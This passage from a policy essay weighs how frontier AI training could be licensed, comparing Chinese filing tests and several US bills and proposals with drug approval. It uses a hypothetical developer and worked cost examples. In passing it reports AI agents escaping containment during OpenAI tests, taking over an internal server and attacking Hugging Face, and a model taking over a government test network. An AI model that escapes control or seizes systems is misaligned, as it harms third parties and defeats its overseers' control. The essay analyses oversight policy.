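- Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.
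- The model answers at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model faces at least 300 questions that it ought to refuse, and must refuse at least 95 per cent.

The provider or an outside assessor runs these tests first. The regulator's provincial office then tests the service, and the national office makes the final decision. Approved services appear on a public list, which had 302 entries at the end of 2024. A company that builds its product on a listed model goes through a simpler registration.

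China's "filing" requirement works in practice as a release licence rather than a notification, because companies generally wait for approval before they launch. Chinese providers know the pass marks in advance, and anyone can look up which services have passed, neither of which is true under the American framework.

The Chinese tests mainly cover the content users will see, including its politics. A model could pass after answering 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused, even if all 15 involved weapons. The tests are not designed to show whether the model could break into a network or escape from its developer.

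The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing. The exemption makes sense for a regulator that wants to control what the public reads, but it means that the Chinese system, like the American one, would miss the theft or escape of a model before release.

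### What officials would need to know under the American proposals

Anthropic and several members of Congress have proposed replacing the present arrangement with a statute. Their proposals differ in how much officials would need to know before they could stop a model. Only three of the proposals in the table have been introduced as bills.

| Proposal | Form in December 2026 | What officials would receive | What it would take to stop a model |
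|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Incident reports, audits and warnings from licensed assessors | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary determination for up to 45 days |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Senate bill | Weights and technical details before release | Apparently no power to refuse release after testing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in both houses | Left largely to a future agency | Nothing during the pause, because advanced development would already be unlawful |
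| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Safety frameworks and incident reports | A serious and immediate danger |
| Anthropic's proposal | Private draft | Safety plans, incident reports and evaluators' warnings | An order from a federal judge |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework | Results from government test facilities, and executives' certifications | Nothing before release, because high-risk systems would need approval |

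The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed draft. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, which is the same scale of harm as in the state laws. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The Secretary of Commerce could act before any harm occurred, but only if the risk was "present or impending".

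That would have been hard to establish in early July. OpenAI's responders knew by the 5th that agents had taken over an internal server, but that would have been weak evidence of an impending billion-dollar loss. The bill would require developers to report much smaller events.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. Unlike the state laws, the bill would count the theft of a model's weights even if nobody got hurt. So officials would learn about many events they had no power to stop.

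The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, which would lapse after 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the matter. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order with a written finding. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. This timetable leaves little time to establish what a model can do, given that the AI Security Institute spent five months just building its hardest cyber test.

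The written finding must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, and the assessment must then use those methods. This gives the department a reason not to publish any. The developer could ask a court to review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If an order idled Aldermere's 60,000 chips for 45 days, the company would lose about $130 million before it could bring an ordinary challenge.

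The power to suspend development might also start late, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. Aldermere's second model, which uses 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 87 days of pretraining, would pass that threshold after about 48 days. Until then, Aldermere could argue that the model was not yet a frontier model, so officials could not suspend its development. A court might reject that argument, but Congress could rule it out by including planned compute in the definition. The bill also lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could not respond if developers became able to train dangerous models with less compute.

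The bill would make these orders the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. The bill would probably have prevented the June export controls if catastrophic risk was the reason for them. But the government could give a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a rival state, and the courts would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

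Much of the Secretary's information would come from licensed independent verification organizations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that these organizations could see unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verification organization. For smaller developers, the Secretary would depend more on what the companies reported. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many tasks of a new Commerce Department office, including reviewing incident reports, licensing the assessors and advising on emergency orders.

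Senator Mark Warner's bill would give officials better evidence but apparently less power. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). With the weights, the NSA could test the model without its safeguards. But a developer that delivered them on time could seemingly release the model 21 days later whatever the tests found. The minimum fine for failing to comply is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which a large developer could afford. The text from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) describes the testing as "prior to public release", so the bill probably wouldn't cover a model that stayed inside the company.

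Anthropic's draft would use a standard of harm similar to the FRONTIER Act's, but the Commerce Department would need a judge's order to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no other federal agency could suspend one. Anthropic would benefit from this limit after its experience in June. A judge would provide the independent check that Conner and Cato want. However, officials would need persuasive evidence before they could stop a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they could gather some of it while the model was suspended.

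OpenAI published proposals in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that they gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how anyone would measure risk or set thresholds. The same criticism applies, to some extent, to most of the other proposals.

The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November, would combine safety frameworks and incident reports with a targeted emergency power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as a minimum standard that states could exceed. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the text, so it is too early to compare the evidence the act would require.

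Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal is closest to licensing. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Before releasing a high-risk system, developers would have to demonstrate in an isolated government facility that it was safe. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, a personal signature that the state laws don't require.

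But a charter would need renewal only every ten years, and it is hard to imagine Congress evaluating a company's sandbox tests. The framework doesn't provide a separate licence for each training run or define "AI company".

The pause that Sanders and Casar propose would require officials to know less about each model, because they would only have to determine whether someone was conducting a training run, not whether the run was safe. But a pause would increase the incentive to hide runs, so officials would need good information about chips and data centres.

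The bill's ban on superintelligence would be harder to apply. According to Crowell & Moring, the definition includes the ability to accelerate AI research, to access secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Existing models already seem able to break into secured systems in some settings. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might cover models already on sale. If a model had to meet all of them, officials would have to test for each, which they could not do before training.

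### Prospects after the midterm elections

None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only weaker state laws and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, giving officials information that the original bill does not specifically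 require.

A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. President Trump could then veto the bill. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including up to 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. He thinks a strong standalone bill would struggle to get that much support, but sees signs that whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and shutdown requirements might. If he is right, Congress may give officials more information about frontier models well before it gives them the power to refuse a training run.

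## The limits of approval by one authority

Even with good reports and tests, a licensing authority could learn a crucial fact too late, misjudge it, or refuse a training run that a company abroad then carries out. Some critics conclude that no single body should have the power to approve frontier AI. They have good arguments, but they often overlook how the power to refuse a licence affects a developer long before the authority makes a decision.

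### What a veto adds to testing

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares AI licensing with how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. It uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which the regulator can make a company test its product and can use the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Such a system gives companies a reason to do more testing than they otherwise would.

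Suppose Aldermere expects a new model to earn $1 billion. It thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cost Aldermere $200 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and would cost other people far more. A further test costs $20 million. Without a licensing law, Aldermere has no commercial reason to buy the test, because even a dangerous model would earn it $800 million. Now suppose an authority refuses any application without the test. If the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones, Aldermere has an 86.5 per cent chance of passing, and the test is worth more than $860 million to it.

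Drug companies earn most of their money from their newest products, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next application. Frontier developers, which replace their models every few months, would depend on a licensing authority's goodwill in much the same way.

The history of American drug law supports this argument. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but only after they had gone on sale. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The manufacturer had not tested it for toxicity, and no law required such a test. In 1938 Congress required review before sale, and in 1962 it added a requirement for proof of effectiveness.

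### Where the comparison with medicines fails

Carpenter and Ezell list several conditions that make it possible to approve medicines this way, and doubt that frontier AI meets them yet.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A molecule that stays the same | A model that developers and customers keep modifying |
| Identifiable companies | Patents, trials and registration reveal who they are | The leading developers are well known, but many others can alter a model |
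| Measurable harms | Regulators know to look for liver damage, for example, and can study large samples | Some harms have never happened, and nobody can assign them reliable probabilities |
| Visible testing | Trials involve hospitals, patients and outside scientists | A developer can test a model privately |
| Visible development and sales | Doctors and insurers help to exclude unapproved products | A company can train a model in secret, and anyone can download published weights |

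The two most serious obstacles seem to be the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Testers tend to look for harms they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, regulators ran stress tests on the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

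An abandoned drug is also fairly harmless on a laboratory shelf, whereas a thief can copy and use an abandoned model.

The paper doesn't claim that these obstacles are permanent. Since it appeared, for example, developers have let outside evaluators into their offices, which makes testing more visible. But drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and the paper acknowledges that the worst AI risks might leave no chance to learn from mistakes.

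### Knowledge that stays with the developer

A system with one approving authority depends on five premises:

- the authority can learn the decisive facts in time
- it can judge them
- its decisions keep pace with development
- a refusal binds others who could train a similar model
- officials use the power for its stated purpose

The oldest argument against approval by one authority comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that a central planner cannot run an economy well because much of the necessary knowledge concerns particular times and places. Official statistics leave out small differences that may decide a particular case. He did not think a society could solve this problem "by first communicating all this knowledge to a central board".

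His argument applies quite well to AI training. An engineer who has watched a run for a month may suspect that a grader is rewarding the wrong behaviour well before she can prove it. A regulator will not learn of her suspicion from the escape rate entered on an application form. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* goes further, arguing that neither Washington nor the states can regulate AI effectively because both lack the knowledge, incentives and institutional capacity.

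The attack on Hugging Face complicates the case both for central approval and for leaving decisions to developers. OpenAI's on-call staff were close to the facts in June 2026, but advised that the test need not stop. A distant authority might have done no better. Hayek himself accepted that the person on the spot can't decide on local knowledge alone, and he relied on prices to convey the other information they need. OpenAI's staff had no price that reflected what Hugging Face stood to lose. The case for leaving a decision to the people on the spot is much weaker when they don't bear most of the damage from a mistake.

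Developers also lack some relevant facts. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* points out that the US government has classified intelligence that no private company can replicate. Officials might know, for example, that a foreign spy agency is trying to steal a particular model. They could also compare incidents at several companies.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI could weaken Hayek's objection by recording knowledge that used to stay in people's heads and by helping decision-makers process more of it. For example, an authority could use models to read training logs. But AI agents also produce far more logs to read, and the developer can use the same tools, so it is unclear whether the authority would catch up with the developer.

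### Whether the authority can judge the evidence

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) doubt that regulators could write good standards for a general-purpose model. Tests before sale work best when they resemble how people will use the product, as crash tests do for cars, but nobody knows all the uses of a frontier model when its developer finishes training it. Officials can learn to assess software that uses AI, as the FDA did in approving 950 medical devices with AI by August 2024. Each of those devices, however, had a particular medical purpose.

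The authority would also need skilled staff. The UK's AISI, one of the largest government teams in this field, said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, and it does not have to decide licence applications. Carpenter and Ezell put the number of American bank examiners at more than 60,000 in 2022, although the official count they cite appears to include people who work for private firms. One regulator placed 65 people at JPMorgan Chase. An AI authority that did the same at each of five developers would need 325 people, plus staff to review applications.

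The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argues that governments have some ability to evaluate models but the private sector has more. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical expertise in government, warns that a shortage of talent could make regulation counterproductive. An authority that doesn't understand an application may approve it because it looks professional or refuse it because it looks unfamiliar.

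An authority doesn't need to know as much about building models as the developer does. The applicant has to make the case, so officials mainly need to recognise gaps in its argument. For example, a reviewer could object to Aldermere's pooled escape rate without knowing how to train a model. Gaps that the developer has concealed or missed would be much harder to find.

### Keeping pace with development

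The FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review a drug application between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, according to figures that Guha and colleagues cite. Researchers found that the agency may have saved some of that time by relying on less evidence. Aldermere's pretraining takes 87 days, so a ten-month review would last more than three times as long as the training it was meant to authorise.

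Delays would also build up. Suppose ten developers each make six applications a year, and the authority has four teams that can each decide 12 a year. The authority would receive 60 applications a year and decide 48, so after two years 24 would be waiting, or six months' work. A fifth team would raise capacity to 60, but queues would still form whenever several developers applied at once. Guha and colleagues expect more models to need licences as training gets cheaper, and renewals would add to the work.

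The authority could approve some changes in advance. The FDA has begun to explore this for AI devices through "predetermined change control plans", which let a company make limited updates under the original approval. Aldermere's licence might allow any update that used less than 1 per cent of the original compute, added no tools and passed the same escape test. The company would report the update but would not have to wait for approval.

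Such a plan would spare the authority most routine work. It would help less with the most important updates, because the authority would have to anticipate which small changes could be dangerous. It would also miss bad behavior that emerges during reinforcement learning.

### Developers the licence does not bind

Refusing a license may only delay the danger if a developer abroad can soon build an equivalent model. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan raised this objection in 2023 in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers could ignore a licensing law, and that governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to find them as training costs fell. The compute needed to train an image classifier to the same standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the most capable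 open language models, was trained in two months on fewer than 400 chips. They thought licensing could delay the danger by a few years at most.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* suggests that approval by one authority could gain even less time than previously thought. It says the gap between the most capable models and those anyone can use is "at most a few months". Estimates from late 2025 were broadly similar. The research group Epoch AI estimated that models with published weights were about three months behind on average, and AISI estimated four to eight months. These estimates rely heavily on test scores, so the gap for a particular dangerous ability could be shorter or longer.

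Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and an American authority can't refuse them permission to train. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that open models running on consumer hardware will eventually pose the same risks as today's frontier models unless governments intervene.

The objection is strongest when the danger is that many people will misuse a new ability, and it applies less to accidents during a particular run. If the authority had refused permission for the tests in which OpenAI's agents escaped, similar models in China would not have caused the attack on Hugging Face. A licence condition on containment protects people from the developer it binds, even if other developers are careless.

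A delay of a few months can also be valuable. Four months would be enough if hospitals and power companies need three months to repair the flaws a new model can find, but would help much less if they need two years. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, but they would put most of the effort into resilience, such as finding flaws in hospital software and screening orders for synthetic DNA, because these defences help wherever an attack comes from.

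They also note that automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders benefited because the tools were freely available. This is good evidence that new attack tools don't always favour attackers. But the comparison looks less reassuring after a result that came later than the essay, in which GPT-6 Astra went beyond finding flaws and took over AISI's whole test network in all of its completed runs.

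### When the evidence is agreed but the decision is not

Even a well-informed authority will sometimes approve a dangerous run or refuse a safe one. Let p be the probability that a run is dangerous, H the harm from approving a dangerous run, and B the benefit lost by refusing a safe one. The expected cost of approval is pH, and the expected cost of refusal is (1 − p)B. Approval is the better choice when

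pH < (1 − p)B,

which gives

p < B/(B + H).

If H is 100 times B, the limit is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. In the earlier example, a model that passed the test had a 2.4 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is above this limit.

| Harm compared with lost benefit | Approve if the probability of danger is below | Decision at 2.4 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1 per cent | Approve |
| 20 times | 4.8 per cent | Approve |
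| 100 times | 1.0 per cent | Refuse |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 per cent | Refuse |

Suppose two officials accept the 2.4 per cent figure and agree that a dangerous run would do $100 billion of damage. One values a safe run at $1 billion, roughly what the developer would earn. The other thinks it would also speed up medical research and values it at $5 billion. The first would refuse the run and the second would approve it. Neither has misread the evidence, and a more precise estimate that still came to 2.4 per cent would not settle the dispute. The same could happen if they agreed on the benefit but disagreed about the harm.

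More testing can help if it changes the probability. If an independent second test lowered the risk from 2.4 to 0.5 per cent, both officials would approve. With H at $100 billion and B at $1 billion, refusing every model that had passed one test would cost an average of $0.98 billion per application. Testing again and approving only the models that passed would reduce that to $0.58 billion. The second test is therefore worth up to about $400 million, or more than four months of idle chips at Aldermere. It would be worth much less if it tended to miss the same problems as the first.

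H should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent, which depends on what other developers would do. If a foreign company would soon cause 90 per cent of the same harm anyway, H falls from 100 times B to 10 times B, and the limit rises to 9.1 per cent. The authority would then approve a run it would otherwise refuse. B may fall as well, because customers could use the foreign model instead.

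Critics object that the formula makes guesses look precise. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there is no record of similar events, as there is for car accidents, and no exact model, as there is for poker. Forecasters' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody can reliably measure the benefits that restrictions prevent. Anyone who treats human extinction as an infinite loss would have to refuse every run with any chance of causing it, including one that would probably make later models safer.

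These are good reasons not to decide licences by a precise formula. But the authority still has to approve or refuse each run, and either choice implies a view of how bad it is to wrongly approve a run compared with wrongly refusing one. A legislature could at least state that view in general terms before applications arrive. The Economist similarly would have elected leaders decide how much risk to tolerate and specialists evaluate the models.

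### Political discretion

Disputed values also let officials act on other motives. An official can assume a very large H to punish a company or a large B to help it, and cite the same test results either way. The Cato Institute worries that a president could use safety powers against a developer whose model seemed "too woke" or spread supposed misinformation. It argues that power over models is partly power over speech, because people use AI to write and publish.

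Security law has been used in this way before. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan, who describe the episode, fear that AI controls would expand from approval of releases to limits on open weights and even on researchers' movements. They ask supporters of such controls where they would stop.

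American officials influenced model releases in 2026 without a licensing statute, so refusing to create a licence would not remove this danger. A statute that required published standards, written reasons and deadlines would probably leave officials less discretion than they have now, but a determined government could still appoint loyal officials to apply the standards.

### The advantage of incumbents

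Even without political favours, a licensing system could protect the largest companies from competition. If an application costs $30 million in tests and staff time, it adds 0.3 per cent to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, and 30 per cent to those of one that spends $100 million. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $1.141 billion. Most of that sum pays for research and trials, some of which companies would do anyway, but it suggests how hard it can become for new companies to enter a regulated market.

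Incumbents may also help write the rules. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman called for a licensing agency and Microsoft's president soon said much the same. This doesn't prove that either company wanted to exclude competitors. But Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health-care occupations, so regulators have reason to be careful.

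Kapoor and Narayanan add that a less competitive market could be less safe. If thousands of products use one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of those products. A job applicant whom the model rates badly might be turned down by every employer that uses it.

However, few companies can afford frontier training even when no licence is required. Some studies of health care in the United States have found that occupational licensing sometimes improved quality. The concentration that critics fear may also make licensing easier to run. According to Carpenter and Ezell, approval regulation may depend on having only a few large companies, because a regulator can't watch hundreds of laboratories.

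*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies rather than regulating particular models or uses. This would spare small start-ups the cost, but like any test based on company size, it could miss an important developer that is still small. OpenAI, for example, was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

Rules that limit officials' discretion can increase incumbents' advantage. Detailed written standards leave less room for favouritism, but companies with large compliance departments find them easier to meet. An official with more discretion could make allowances for a start-up with an unusual design, but could also favour a friend's company.

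### Alternatives to a single approver

A legislature could add other institutions to the authority, or replace it with them.

| Remedy | Premise it helps to repair | New weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional licences | The authority learns the facts in time | Developers may neglect the follow-up tests |
| Several accredited evaluators | The authority can judge the evidence and keep pace | Developers may look for the most lenient evaluator |
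| Appeal to courts | Officials use the power for its stated purpose | Appeals cause delay and mostly help refused applicants |
| Liability | Someone who knows the facts makes the decision | Compensation is limited to what the developer can pay |
| Regulatory markets | Regulators have enough skill and speed | Private regulators may compete by being lenient |
| International recognition | A refusal binds others | One country's weak approval may spread |

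A provisional licence would let Aldermere complete a tenth of its run, or offer its model to 10,000 customers, while the authority gathered evidence. But companies can leave promised studies unfinished for years after approval. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies, and had submitted another eight for review. A provisional AI licence should therefore expire automatically if the results don't arrive. Even then, officials might hesitate to let it expire once many businesses depended on the model.

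Several evaluators could share the work, and each might notice things the others missed. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that setting up a dedicated licensing agency and its standards could take months or years, whereas some qualified evaluators already exist. The Economist suggests copying finance and electric power, where industry bodies do some of the oversight under government supervision.

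If an authority consults several evaluators, its error rate depends on how it combines their opinions. Suppose three evaluators each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models, and their errors are independent. If a developer needs approval from only one and can try all three, a dangerous model has a 49 per cent chance of getting through. If all three must approve, the chance falls to 0.8 per cent. But if each wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe models, 27 per cent of them would fail. Real evaluators' errors would overlap, so requiring all three approvals would catch fewer dangerous models than this calculation suggests.

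Courts could make officials explain a refusal and apply the same standard to every developer. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the US Constitution doesn't rule out model licensing, but that the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Otherwise nobody would know what procedure a developer was entitled to before losing a licence. Judges would have to assess the same technical evidence as the authority, usually with less expertise. They would also hear mostly from developers, because people whom a model might later harm will rarely know to challenge its approval. If refusals lead to lawsuits much more often than approvals do, officials may become too willing to approve.

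Liability leaves the decision with the developer, which usually knows the most, and makes the developer pay for mistakes. In this respect, it is the remedy closest to Hayek's view. National Law Review describes a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan that would make developers liable when AI systems cause harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person.

Liability works poorly when a disaster could cause more damage than the company can pay for. Suppose a training run has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and the company can pay at most $10 billion. A $300 million safeguard that removes the risk would prevent $1 billion of expected damage but reduce the company's expected liability by only $100 million, so the company would not buy it. Compulsory insurance could help, though insurers have little experience on which to base premiums. It may also be difficult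 to prove which model caused the harm.

In a regulatory market, the government licenses private regulators and requires developers to hire one. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this for AI in 2019. The government would set the required results, and the private regulators would compete to find good ways to achieve them. They could pay higher salaries and change their rules more quickly than a public agency. But they would also compete for developers' business, which could make them lenient. Before 2008, banks paid credit-rating agencies, which gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. The government could withdraw a bad regulator's licence if it could measure the results, but catastrophes are rare, and after several years without one it would still know little about which regulators were careful.

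Belfield proposes an international agency to certify countries' rules for frontier AI. Countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. He argues that this would be easier to enforce than nuclear controls in one respect, because only one to three companies handle many of the chipmaking steps, while each controlled nuclear item has six to 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if developers found ways to train frontier models with far less compute or across scattered computers. A country cut off from the chips would also have a stronger reason to make its own.

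Countries might then compete to offer the easiest certified approval. Drug regulation gives some reason for optimism, since Europe's rules were once weaker than America's but became stricter. Carpenter and Ezell still worry about making every country's rules the same, because regulators learn from one another's different approaches. A more modest agreement would let countries share test results while each made its own decision. Aldermere could then test once and apply in several countries, but a country that refused its application could not stop it from training the model elsewhere.
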